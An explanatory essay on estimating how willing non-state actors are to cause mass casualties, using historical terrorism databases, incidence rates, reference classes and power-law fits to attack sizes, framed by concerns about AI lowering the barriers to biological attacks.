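# Estimating how willing non-state actors are to cause mass harm, from historical attack data

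## Willingness, capability and what a base rate can measure

Researchers who study catastrophic misuse try to estimate how likely it is that a non-state actor, an individual or group not acting for a government, will use some technology to kill very large numbers of people. Such an actor must be both able and willing to do it. So far, weapons on that scale have required skills, materials and money that few people outside governments have. If a technology removes those requirements, the danger then depends on how many of the newly capable people would choose to attack. AI has made this question pressing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes a disturbed loner who can carry out a school shooting today but probably cannot release a plague. He fears that an AI system could give such a person the abilities of a trained virologist.

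An estimate of the risk depends on how many actors will be capable of causing mass harm and how many will be willing. Capability depends mostly on technology, including what the weapon costs, how easily people can find the information, and what materials and staff it takes. Willingness is the readiness to attempt a given harm, measured as the share of people who would try in a year under stated conditions.

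Four kinds of research provide evidence about willingness. Historical research counts past events, such as terrorist attacks, genocides and murders by people who hoped to kill everyone, and studies the people responsible. Security research tries to identify and monitor the actors who look most worrying now. Psychologists can measure how common certain traits and wishes are, such as the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, or a wish that humanity would end. Structural research examines the conditions that raise or lower political violence, and how those conditions may change.

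Quantitative work on willingness tends to begin with historical counts because the other approaches are less good at producing a number. Many more people hold violent wishes than act on them, security services keep most of their files secret, and structural factors can only adjust an existing estimate of the rate.

In 2016 Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, complained that scholars of existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects) had studied dangerous technologies closely but had so far almost ignored the people who might use them. Since a tool does no harm until someone uses it, Torres proposed in *Agential Risks* (2016) to study the "agent-tool coupling", the pairing of a user with a weapon.

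*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. World A has many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world, and nearly every citizen has access to them. World B has only one, and a quarter of the population has access to it. World B is preferable if we consider only the weapons, but world A is preferable if its inhabitants are pacifists and those of world B are psychopaths. If the worlds differed only in access and willingness, world B would become more dangerous once its inhabitants were more than four times as willing to use such weapons as those of world A. The example is not evidence of how peaceful the actual world is. Torres later sorts dangerous agents into types but does not estimate a rate for them.

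In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined a world where physics let anyone make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thought people would destroy cities, because among billions some would use the bomb out of hatred, delusion, revenge, greed or curiosity. He called those who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and thought it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

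Bostrom offered the figure as plausible rather than measured, and he gave it no unit of time. If one person in a million would do such a thing at some point in fifty years of adult life, the yearly rate is 0.02 per million. He also saw that the risk depends on how much the residual overlaps with the people who have the means, as well as on its size.

### The basic formula

The simplest way to write that overlap down is as a product:

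expected attempts per year = number of capable people × yearly rate of willingness

Suppose 100,000 people could carry out some attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. The expected number of attempts is 100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade. If attempts arise independently at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−rt), where *r* is the expected number per year. Over ten years, that chance is 63 percent. The table varies the inputs, all of which are invented for the example.

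| Capable people | Willing, per million per year | Expected attempts per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | over 99.9% |

Overstating either willingness or the number of capable people tenfold overstates the expected number of attempts tenfold. If each factor could be ten times too high or too low, their product could be off by a factor of 100 in the worst case, and by about 26 if the two errors are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Better knowledge of one factor does not reduce the uncertainty in the other. If laboratory trials established the number of capable people to within a factor of two, but willingness stayed uncertain by a factor of ten, the product would still be uncertain by a factor of about 11 under the same assumptions.

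The chance of at least one attempt behaves differently, because it cannot rise above 100 percent. The same arithmetic applies to an example Torres gives about accidents. If 500 people can each reach a button that ends the world, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake, the chance that somebody presses it within a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent. Halving each person's chance would lower that only to about 92 percent.

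Bostrom makes a related argument about catastrophe as a whole. Nobody knows how destructive a future weapon will be, or therefore how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. He treats every order of magnitude as about equally likely, from a weapon with which one person can kill a million people to one with which one person can kill everyone. That range covers nearly four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing people is a shift of only 0.3 powers of ten, so it changes the outcome in about 8 percent of cases. This agrees with his own estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. On those assumptions, a rough estimate of willingness is still useful, since even a tenfold error shifts the probability of catastrophe by about 25 percentage points. But that result depends mostly on the assumptions. For a weapon of known and limited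 power, such as one that kills a few thousand people per attack, expected deaths are directly proportional to willingness.

### Person-years, base rates and reference classes

Researchers quantify willingness with a measure from epidemiology, the incidence rate. Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* defines it as the number of new cases of a disease divided by the total time that all the people in the study were observed. This time is measured in person-years, each equal to one person observed for one year. Usually nobody has followed each person individually, so the University of Washington's *Introduction to Epidemiology in Global Health* explains that the total can be estimated by multiplying the average number of people at risk by the length of the period. For example, a population of ten million over ten years contributes 100 million person-years, and five attacks in that period give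 a rate of 0.05 per million person-years.

A figure like this, for a defined event, population and period, is a base rate. Forecasters can use it as a first guess about the future, before they consider what might have changed. The calculation treats people and years as interchangeable. Martin points out in *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* that 100 people followed for two years yield the same denominator as 200 followed for one. This works well when the underlying rate is steady, but terrorism tends to come in waves, so a ten-year average may not describe any of the ten years well.

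The rarity of attacks also makes their rate statistically uncertain. If no attack of some kind occurred in 100 million person-years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03 per million person-years at the 95 percent confidence level. A record with no attacks gives only an upper bound on the rate, and lowering that bound requires more person-years without an attack.

A larger problem is who counts as "at risk". The University of Washington course excludes people who cannot catch a disease from the denominator. Terrorist attack rates normally use whole populations, in which most people could not have carried out a sophisticated attack even if they had wanted to. The result measures how often attacks happen, but the formula requires the rate of willingness among capable people.

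Choosing a population is part of choosing a reference class, the set of past cases judged similar enough to inform an estimate of a new one. Any event belongs to many such sets, and its apparent probability depends on which one is used. Philosophers long treated this as a defect of theories that define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main interpretations of probability face versions of the same problem, so an analyst cannot avoid it by calling the estimate a degree of belief.

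The choice of population can greatly change a base rate, as the anthrax letters of 2001 show. Investigators suspect Bruce Ivins, a US biodefense researcher, of mailing them. If, in round numbers, the country had 250 million adults over a twenty-year period, and 25,000 of them did comparable scientific work, then one attacker among all adults is one per five billion person-years, or 0.0002 per million. One attacker among the scientists is one per 500,000 person-years, or 2 per million, which is 10,000 times higher for the same event.

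Both rates are calculated correctly, but each is easy to misuse. Multiplying the rate for all adults by the 25,000 capable scientists predicts one attack in 200,000 years, although one happened within twenty years. Applying the scientists' rate to all 250 million adults, on the theory that AI will make everyone capable, predicts 500 attempts a year. That prediction would be right only if scientists are about as willing as everybody else, and we cannot tell from the Ivins case whether they are.

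*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) deals with the problem by using several reference classes. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, converts each to attempts per million person-years so that he can compare them, then judges whether each is likely to be too high or too low. He acknowledges that this takes subjective judgement. The approach seems reasonable, since the disagreement between classes gives at least some idea of how uncertain the answer is.

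### Weak will or lack of means

An attack enters the historical record only when someone has the will, the means and an opportunity at the same time. A low count can therefore mean that hardly anyone wants to commit mass murder, or that quite a few people do but almost none of them can.

Ignoring opportunity, suppose the record shows one attack per 100 million person-years. That could mean one person in a million is willing in a given year and one in a hundred is able, or that one in 10,000 is willing and one in 10,000 is able. Counting more attacks can't show which is right, because both give the same rate. But if a technology made everyone able, a country of 100 million people would see 100 attempts a year in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

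Specialists disagree about which picture is more accurate. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim says the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". GNET, a research network on extremists' use of technology, argues that lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation, since wanting to cause mass harm takes no special knowledge. That is a good reason to think the motive could be common, but it isn't evidence that it is.

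*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) puts more weight on desire. Terrorist groups with close ties to a local population need its recruits, money and approval, and indiscriminate killing would put these at risk. This argument is persuasive for insurgents who claim to represent a population, but much less so for lone attackers or closed cults. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera draws two explanations from interviews with biosecurity professionals who have long laboratory experience. They are that biological weapons are hard to make, and that they suit almost nobody's purposes because an attacker cannot aim or time them and has easier ways to kill. Whether someone counts as willing therefore depends on the kind of attack being studied. A person who would kill a great many people, but would always choose a bomb, counts as willing in a study of mass murder and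 as unwilling in a study of biological attack.

Counting attempts as well as completed attacks helps somewhat, because it includes people who were willing but failed for lack of skill. But plots that the police stop quietly, or that the plotter abandons, often never become public. Righetti finds about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, while some specialists he consulted believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If they are right, more than 95 percent of cases are missing from the public record.

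Even a complete list of attempts would omit people who never began because the project looked hopeless. Righetti observes that someone who expects a year's work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. Willingness may therefore rise as the task gets easier. If it does, the two factors in the basic formula are not independent, and a rate measured while an attack is difficult will be too low once it becomes easy.

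It is also unclear whose willingness the record captures. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which Amodei thinks is a selection effect. When an attack demands great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, even if skilled people are generally less inclined to try. He suspects they are less inclined, because someone who could build a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a stable career and a lot to lose. If so, a rate drawn from capable people understates the willingness of everyone else. Righetti's interviewees gave reasons to expect the reverse, at least for biology, since trained biologists are more aware that the option exists and more likely to succeed at it. He assigns them a higher rate than other people. The disagreement matters a good deal because most of the people AI would make capable lack that training.

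Some of the better evidence on willingness alone comes from crimes that need little skill. Where almost anyone can get the means, as with shootings in the United States, the number of attacks is a better measure of how many people want to commit them. Amodei expects that if AI removed the limits on ability, many people with the motive but little skill would begin to attempt larger attacks, just as such people already attempt school shootings. He thinks the best objection to his view is that making a biological weapon would take months even with an AI system's help, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience. If so, a rate taken from shootings would be too high for such a long project, and we cannot tell from shootings by how much.

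## Counting attacks per million people

Researchers have recorded terrorist attacks worldwide for half a century, so counting attacks is a natural first way to estimate a rate of willingness. Rose Hadshar, whose analysis Righetti later drew on, used such a count to compare populations and political groups in *How big are risks from non-state actors?* (2022). Her data came from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), the University of Maryland's record of attacks since 1970. For each group, she divided the average number of attacks a year from 2010 to 2019 by the number of people in the group. She presented the results as one piece of evidence about willingness and did not attempt an overall estimate.

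Hadshar counted 10,600 attacks a year worldwide among 7.34 billion people, or 1.44 attacks per million people per year. She reports 1.45, presumably because she rounded the inputs after calculating the rate. She defines the West as the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. There she counted 274 attacks a year among 906 million people, or 0.30 per million.

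The choice between the two rates depends on where the capable people will be. Hadshar suggests the Western rate if access to dangerous technology will be concentrated in richer, more stable countries. A forecaster who expects a mixture can take a weighted average of the Western and non-Western rates. Outside the West, 10,326 attacks among 6.43 billion people come to 1.6 per million. If 60 percent of capable people lived in the West, the combined rate would be 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 1.6, or about 0.8 per million. This assumes that capable people are as likely to attack as their neighbours, which is doubtful where most attackers are fighters in a civil war.

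Both denominators also include children. If three in ten people worldwide are under 18 and almost none of them carry out attacks, the rate is about 2.1 per million adults. This correction is much smaller than the others in this section.

Hadshar then did the same division for groups that share a religion, a political position or a cause. The table shows some of the results, with the inputs from her appendices.

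| Group | Attacks per year | People in group | Attacks per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Irish nationalists | 24.7 | 434,000 | 57 |
| Northern Irish unionists | 4.6 | 578,000 | 8 |
| US Muslims | 4.2 | 2.55 million | 1.7 |
| UK right (self-described) | 3.6 | 5.77 million | 0.6 |
| UK Muslims | 1.5 | 3.23 million | 0.5 |
| UK left (self-described) | 1.8 | 5.77 million | 0.3 |
| Republicans who think political violence is sometimes justified | 16.4 | 77.4 million | 0.21 |
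| Democrats who think political violence is sometimes justified | 2.2 | 57.5 million | 0.04 |
| US opponents of abortion | 1.3 | 150 million | 0.01 |
| US environmentalists (active participants) | 0.8 | 58.5 million | 0.01 |

Hadshar cautions against using these rates to rank the groups. Some groups include everyone who accepts a label, while others include only people who gave a particular answer about violence. She chose groups she already knew something about and could find data for. Several group sizes come from a single survey, and some date from as early as 2007, outside the period in which she counted attacks.

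The rates in her table vary by nearly four orders of magnitude, since 57 is 5,700 times 0.01, though she writes in her discussion that they vary by around two. Two orders of magnitude would only cover the range from Northern Irish nationalists down to the British right. The correct figure matters for estimating how far a future group might depart from the average. The highest rate is about 40 times the world average, and the lowest is less than a hundredth of it.

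Most of the rates follow from the appendices, but two that I have left out of the table do not.

The rates Hadshar lists for vegans don't match the attack and population figures. Dividing 0.8 attacks a year by one million American vegans gives 0.8 per million, but she lists 0.1. For British vegans the division gives 0.2, and she also lists 0.1. The appendices combine animal-rights attacks with environmentalist ones, so she may have counted only the animal-rights attacks for vegans.

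The lowest rates also depend on very few events. The rate of 0.016 per million for British people who name the environment as a top issue is based on three attacks in ten years. If attacks occur independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is about 0.003 to 0.046 per million. The rate for US Muslims is based on 42 attacks, so its interval is proportionally much narrower, from 1.2 to 2.2 per million. Both intervals are too narrow if the same people carried out several of the attacks.

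### What the denominator does

Hadshar lists several possible sizes for most groups, so we can hold the number of attacks fixed and change only the population. In the next table, the rates for voters and for people who think suicide bombing is "often" justified are new calculations from her inputs.

| Attacks per year | Population used | People | Attacks per million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2, by Islamists in the US | All US Muslims | 2.55 million | 1.7 |
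| | Those who told a survey that suicide bombing to defend Islam is sometimes justified | 179,000 | 23 |
| | Those who told it that such violence is often justified | 25,500 | 165 |
| 24.7, by Irish republicans | Voters for nationalist parties | 757,000 | 33 |
| | Self-described nationalists | 434,000 | 57 |
| | People with a lot of sympathy for republican violence | 94,300 | 262 |
| 1.8, by the British left | Self-described left-wing people | 5.77 million | 0.3 |
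| | Voters for small far-left parties | 26,800 | 67 |

The same 4.2 attacks a year give a rate of 1.7, 23 or 165 per million, depending on which population is counted. Under the last definition of the British left, its rate exceeds the rate for Northern Irish nationalists in Hadshar's main table, although left-wing attackers struck fewer than twice a year.

A narrower denominator raises the rate because it removes people while keeping all the attacks. The higher rate is valid if every attacker belonged to the smaller group, but nobody surveyed the attackers to check. If only half of the 4.2 attacks came from people who would have told a pollster that suicide bombing is sometimes justified, the rate for that group would be about 12 per million. The smallest groups are also the hardest to measure. In a survey of 1,000 people, 1 percent is ten respondents, so a few careless answers can change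 the estimated size of the group by a third.

Survey wording can distort a comparison even more. The GTD has about four times as many right-wing attacks in the United States as Islamist ones, yet Hadshar's rate for the "radical right" is about a hundred times lower than her rate for "radical" US Muslims, because she puts 77.4 million people in the first group and 179,000 in the second. The first group's size comes from questions such as whether citizens are ever justified in taking violent action against their government. Someone could say yes with the American Revolution in mind. The second group's size comes from a question about suicide bombing, which far fewer people would endorse. Hadshar suspects that moderate Muslims are less willing than moderate Democrats to tell a pollster that violence is sometimes justified, which would inflate the rate for Muslims who do say so.

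She also appears to have multiplied some American survey percentages by the whole population, including children. For example, she counts 33.2 million people in a conservative group that makes up 10 percent of the public, which implies a public of 332 million. Counting only adults would raise the attack rates for these groups by roughly 30 percent.

For estimating risk, the right denominator is the population from which the capable people will come. Suppose 7 percent of a population hold some extreme belief, all attackers come from that 7 percent, and the annual rate among them is 23 per million. The rate for the whole population is then 0.07 × 23, or 1.6 per million. If 10,000 people chosen without regard to belief become capable of an attack, applying 1.6 per million to all of them gives 0.016 expected attempts a year, as does applying 23 per million to the 700 believers among them. Applying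 23 per million to all 10,000 would overstate the risk by a factor of 14.

### Attacks and attackers

The formula for expected attempts needs a rate per person, whereas Hadshar's numerator is a number of attacks. One cell may strike many times in a year, and a single attack may need many people. To convert one into the other:

people who attack per year = attacks per year × average people per attack ÷ average attacks per person

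The same number of attacks per million people can come from very different numbers of attackers. Republican attacks in Northern Ireland total about 25 a year, or 57 per million nationalists. If a single cell of ten people carried out all of them, there were 23 attackers per million. If each attack involved five people who took part in no others, there were 125 attackers, or 288 per million.

The database's counting rules add to the problem. The *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (START, 2021) counts four truck bombs that explode almost simultaneously in different parts of a city as four incidents, but militants who shoot five guards at a refinery and then blow up the refinery as one. START, the University of Maryland consortium that built the database, records the number of perpetrators when it can, but news reports often omit it. When reports give only a minimum, such as "at least 11",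 the coders enter that minimum.

In *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate* (2021), Marc Sageman, a terrorism researcher and former CIA officer, counts people rather than attacks. He estimates that about three new "global neojihadis" (his term for people who take up violence in the global jihadist cause) emerge per 100 million people in the West each year. That is 0.03 per million, a tenth of Hadshar's Western rate. Much of the difference arises because Hadshar includes attacks by every kind of movement, not just global jihadists.

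An earlier book by Sageman shows how he arrives at such a rate. The Intercept's *Misunderstanding Terrorism* (2017) reports that he found 66 jihadist plots in Western countries over ten years, with 220 perpetrators. He excluded non-violent offences, such as sending money, and sting operations in which an undercover agent had developed the plot. That averages 22 perpetrators a year, or 0.031 per million among the countries' 700 million people. Among their roughly 25 million Muslims, the rate is 0.88 per million. Counting plots instead of perpetrators gives 0.009 per million people in the whole population. The highest rate is more than 90 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same 66 plots.

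Other counts suggest that 0.03 per million is about right for people who attack or come close to attacking. RAND, the US research institute, found that an average of 11 people a year carried out jihadist attacks in the United States, or were arrested for plotting them, in the 15 years after September 2001. With a population of about 310 million, that is 0.035 per million. The two figures agree only approximately, since the counts cover different places and may treat sting operations differently.

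Looser definitions of involvement give much higher figures. According to Hadshar's appendices, about 40 people a year were charged with jihadist terrorism in the United States, and about 60 a year tried to join the Islamic State. These are 16 and 24 per million US Muslims, compared with 4.3 per million for RAND's count. The higher figures are weak evidence about people's willingness to plot to kill strangers at home, because travelling to join an army is a different decision.

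Sageman's main concern is what such a low rate means for the police. He imagines a test that identifies every one of the 22 terrorists and wrongly accuses only 1 percent of everyone else. Applying it to 25 million people would lead to about 250,000 false arrests, so fewer than one in 11,000 of the people arrested would be a terrorist. This also limits what we can learn about willingness from watch lists, because most people who match a profile will never attack anyone, and the length of the list mostly reflects how often the profile is wrong.

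### What the database counts as an attack

START defines terrorism as the threatened or actual use of illegal force by a non-state actor to reach a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear, coercion or intimidation. In practice, its coders include an act only if it was intentional, it involved violence or an immediate threat of violence against people or property, and the perpetrators were not acting for a state.

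The incident must also meet at least two of three further criteria:

- The perpetrator had a political, economic, religious or social goal.
- The perpetrator meant to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims.
- The act fell outside legitimate warfare, for instance because it targeted civilians.

For estimates of mass harm, this definition is both too broad and too narrow. It includes arson against empty buildings and many insurgent attacks, and Hadshar notes that most terrorist attacks kill nobody. But a killing done for purely private reasons fails the first criterion, so it is counted only if it meets the other two. Many school shooters probably would not qualify, yet they are the people Amodei has in mind when he worries about a disturbed loner using AI.

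The rule about unfinished attacks matters even more. START includes failed attacks, such as a bomb that does not explode or an arsonist whom the police stop before he lights the fire, but only if the attackers were "out the door", on their way to carry out the attack. Planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies do not count. A man with a knife may leave home an hour after deciding to attack, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon faces months of work first, and could give up or be arrested at any point. If he did, the database would omit him, although Righetti's model would count him as willing after one month of effort. A GTD rate therefore measures attempts at simple attacks fairly well, but attempts at difficult ones poorly.

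Data collection methods have also changed over the years. Pinkerton, a private security company, recorded attacks as they happened from 1970 to 1997, but later lost its record cards for 1993 in an office move. Other teams later reconstructed most of the data for 1998 to 2007, after some news sources had disappeared. START took over all new collection beginning with the attacks of November 2011 and began using machine learning to search a much larger pool of news. START warns users about breaks in the series at the start of 1998, in April 2008 and at the start of 2012. Its *About GTD* adds that comparing 2011 directly with 2012 probably overstates the rise in attacks.

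Hadshar's ten years include two from before the last break, but the effect on her average is probably modest. If the true number of attacks was the same every year and the older method missed half of them, her average would be only 10 percent too low.

Gaps in news coverage may be more serious for the world rate. START requires at least one independent, reliable source for each event, so it records fewer attacks in places where such sources are scarce. Hadshar believes, based on Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, that the GTD contains most attacks from the period she studied. That seems reasonable for Western countries, where a bombing almost always makes the news.

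### The data since 2020

Hadshar's calculation cannot be brought up to date from the same source, because the GTD's public data end in 2020. The US State Department had paid most of the cost of collection since 2012, but its contract ended in May 2018, and Erin Miller, the database's manager, announced that the department had not awarded START a new one. Other American agencies and the German and British governments then funded the work for a time. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that this funding ran out after the team had collected part of the data for 2021. START is still looking for money to resume.

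START also runs a newer database, Terrorism and Targeted Violence in the United States (T2V). It covers plots as well as attacks, which makes it better suited to measuring willingness, though only for one country. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended its support, worth $3 million according to The Diamondback (2025), the university's student newspaper. HSToday's *T2V Terrorism and Targeted Violence Project Terminated* (2025) described T2V as the only centralized public dataset of such plots. Amy Pate, then START's acting director, wrote in its *Letter from the Director* that START had lost grants worth about 40 percent of its annual budget and might have to charge for data it had always given away.

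START won a university award to help move T2V to commercial funding, and it now sells access to the data. START's *August News* (2026) reports 332 terrorist plots in the United States in 2025, up from 235 in 2024. The country has about 340 million people, so the 2025 figure is roughly one plot per million, three times Hadshar's Western rate for attacks. The 41 percent increase in one year shows why a single year makes a poor base rate.

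The best-known current count of attacks worldwide is in the *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, published by the Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank. The index uses TerrorismTracker, a database of incidents that the risk-intelligence company Dragonfly has recorded since January 2007. Human Progress, a website that published the index's main findings, gives 2,944 incidents and 5,582 deaths for 2025. With a world population of 8.2 billion, that is 0.36 incidents per million people, a quarter of Hadshar's world rate.

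The index shows a real decline within its own series, with 22 percent fewer incidents than in 2024 and the lowest total since 2007. But comparing it with the GTD doesn't establish that terrorism has fallen by three quarters. START warns against comparing the GTD with other databases because differences in definitions, sources and working methods can produce apparent trends. Measuring the change since Hadshar's decade would require TerrorismTracker's own figures for 2010 to 2019.

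### Plots missing from the public record

The GTD excludes plots by design, but they might be added from police and press reports. For the American right, Hadshar's appendices include a Washington Post count of 45 plots a year from 2015 to 2020, compared with 16.4 attacks a year in the GTD. Including plots would raise the rate by a factor of 2.7, although part of the difference may come from the Post count's later period.

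Press reports will not fill the whole gap. Righetti points out that American state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves, and may prefer not to publicize them. In his ricin example, the public record gives 0.001 incidents a year per million Americans, while the specialists' estimate gives more than 0.03 people.

The two figures, however, measure slightly different things. The lower one counts incidents, and the higher one counts people with an intention, some of whom may never have bought or made anything. The higher figure is also an opinion that outsiders cannot check. Multiplying every public count by 30 would be rash. Ricin may be unusual, since a person can plan to use it alone and in private, whereas larger conspiracies leave more witnesses. But the example makes it hard to defend a public count as a central estimate of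 willingness. It is safer to treat the count as a minimum and state the assumed number of missing cases.

### A checklist for computing a rate

1. Decide whether to count plots, attempts, attacks or people, and write the definition down before looking at any totals.
2. Take the denominator from the population that will later multiply the rate. If that population consists of adult biologists, a rate for all residents needs an explicit adjustment.
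3. Check that the events and the population cover the same places and years. Hadshar's figures for opponents of abortion, for example, set incidents from the United States, Canada and later Colombia against a population from the United States alone.
4. Give the number of events along with the rate. With fewer than about ten, the statistical uncertainty alone is a factor of two or more in each direction.
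5. If the source counts attacks, state how many people took part in each and how often the same people struck again.
6. Show the result with and without an allowance for plots that never became public.
7. Use one database for the whole period, and look up when its collection methods changed.

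## Separating attacks meant to kill many from all other attacks

Most terrorist attacks kill nobody. Righetti finds in the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) that about 25 percent of attacks in Europe and 11 percent in the United States caused deaths. The share is higher worldwide, since many attacks take place in civil wars. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, count 38,318 deadly attacks among the 98,112 in the database from 1970 to 2007, or 39 percent.

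Attacks with very high death tolls are rare. According to PRI (2017), 72 attacks in 2016 killed 50 or more people, half a percent of that year's total, and only two of them happened in the West. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that only one of 2,944 attacks in 2025 killed more than 100 people.

Willingness to commit mass murder must therefore be rarer than the attack rates in the previous section suggest. If Righetti's two percentages apply to Hadshar's Western rate of 0.30 attacks per million people per year, the rate of deadly attacks is between 0.03 and 0.08 per million people per year.

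But an attack that killed nobody may still have been an attempt to kill. Righetti uses the percentages as evidence of incompetence, assuming that most attackers meant to cause deaths and failed. That is doubtful for many attacks. START's *Global Terrorism Overview* (2020) lists 200 attacks in Nepal in 2019, 98 percent of which killed nobody and were not intended to injure anyone. Most were by a Maoist faction that burned dozens of telecommunication towers in a campaign against communications infrastructure. In *How Many Die in a Typical Terror Attack?*, a 2016 New York Times article, the GTD's manager Erin Miller recalls that terrorists in the 1970s and 1980s often phoned in warnings.

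If every attacker wants to kill and a quarter succeed, 25 percent of attacks are deadly. The figure is the same if half want to kill and half of those succeed, so we cannot tell from the percentage alone which case is closer to the truth.

### Reasons for restraint

Groups with political aims usually kill as a means to something else. Jeff Gill, a political scientist and statistician, makes this point in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (Gill, 2013) by comparing two events from May 2013. In London, two men murdered an off-duty soldier in the street, and in Iraq a coordinated series of attacks killed 449 people. Nearly everyone in Western countries heard about the soldier, but few paid attention to the deaths in Iraq. A group that wants to frighten a Western public may therefore gain little from a higher death toll.

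The wish for attention is a weak reason to expect attackers to limit casualties, because publicity can also reward mass killing. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) point out in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* that the media give more coverage to attacks with many casualties, and that a severe attack can persuade a government that its opponent is strong.

Some groups seem to limit their attacks on civilians when they need supporters. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that jihadists in sub-Saharan Africa have reduced such attacks while they try to win over people in newly captured territory. In Burkina Faso, civilian casualties fell by 84 percent in 2025, although the average attack became deadlier. These groups have killed thousands of people, so their restraint is probably tactical, and they could abandon it if they lost the territory.

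Concern for supporters may also affect the choice of weapon. Righetti notes that a contagious disease could kill people the attackers regard as their own, and that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person.

Some groups have plainly wanted high death tolls. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, and truck bombs in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 in August 2007. On Easter Sunday 2019, eight suicide attackers in Sri Lanka killed more than 250 people at crowded places, including hotels and churches. Such targets are hard to explain except by a wish to kill many people. But someone who would kill hundreds might not want to kill millions, and the few groups that did want to, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, need separate study.

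### Fitting a curve to the largest attacks

Statisticians have tried to estimate how often very large attacks occur without judging the attackers' motives. They fit a curve to the upper tail of the severity distribution, which is the distribution of deaths per attack. The upper tail contains the deadliest attacks.

Clauset and colleagues examined 9,101 deadly attacks between 1968 and mid-2006. They used a database from RAND and the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism (MIPT). Above a cut-off of 12 deaths, the data fitted a power law well. Under a power law, the share of these larger attacks that kill at least *x* people is

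P(X ≥ x) = (x/x_min)^−(α−1)

Here *x_min* is the cut-off, and the exponent *α* determines how quickly large attacks become rare. With *α* = 2.4, attacks that kill at least 2*n* people are 2.6 times rarer than attacks that kill at least *n*, and attacks that kill at least 10*n* are 25 times rarer. These ratios are the same for every *n* above the cut-off.

Under a bell curve, by contrast, values far above the average almost never occur. The three researchers illustrate the difference with American heights. If heights followed a power law with roughly the real average, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

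They found that the sizes of attacks follow power laws in both richer and poorer countries and for different types of weapon, though with different exponents. They concluded that the largest attacks need no separate statistical explanation. This conclusion is only about size, so the people behind the largest attacks could still have had unusual motives.

The power law does not fit small attacks, so the analyst has to decide where the tail begins. Clauset and Woodard use this procedure:

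1. Pick a possible cut-off and set aside all smaller attacks.
2. Find the value of *α* that makes the remaining data most probable. If deaths could take any value, not just whole numbers, this would be *α* = 1 + *n*/Σ ln(*x_i*/*x_min*), where *n* is the number of remaining attacks and *x_i* the deaths in each.
3. Measure the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the actual one.
4. Repeat for other cut-offs, and keep the one with the smallest gap.

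If the cut-off is too low, the fit includes attacks that do not follow the power law, and if it is too high, too few attacks remain to fit. The RAND-MIPT data for 1968 to 2007 contain 13,274 deadly attacks. The best cut-off is ten deaths, with *α* = 2.4 ± 0.1. Only 994 of the attacks, or 7.5 percent, killed at least ten people.

### The chance of an attack as large as 9/11

From these numbers we can calculate how surprising the New York attack was. The chance that one attack in the tail kills at least *x* people is (x/x_min)^−(α−1). The chance that none of *n* independent attacks does so is one minus this, raised to the power *n*. The chance of at least one is therefore

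P = 1 − [1 − (x/x_min)^−(α−1)]^n

For *x* = 2,749 and *x_min* = 10, the ratio is 274.9. Raising it to the power −1.4 gives 0.000385, or about one in 2,600. With *n* = 994, the expected number of attacks at least this large is 0.38 and the probability of at least one is 31.8 percent, which agrees with the paper.

Clauset and Woodard give the chance per attack as 0.0000288, which is easy to combine with the wrong number of attacks. It is the chance for any deadly attack, including those that killed fewer than ten people, so it should be used with *n* = 13,274. Using 994 instead would give less than 3 percent.

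The 32 percent is the chance of at least one such attack somewhere in the world in forty years, which corresponds to a rate of about one per century. The estimate is sensitive to the exponent. It would be 49 percent with *α* = 2.3 and 20 percent with *α* = 2.5.

To allow for this uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data and drew 10,000 random samples with replacement from the rest, each of the same size. They fitted a curve to each sample and averaged the resulting probabilities. They also tried two other curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, under which extremely large attacks are rarer. The data did not clearly favour any of the three.

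| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, cut-off fixed at 10 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, cut-off re-estimated each time | 35% | 18–67% |
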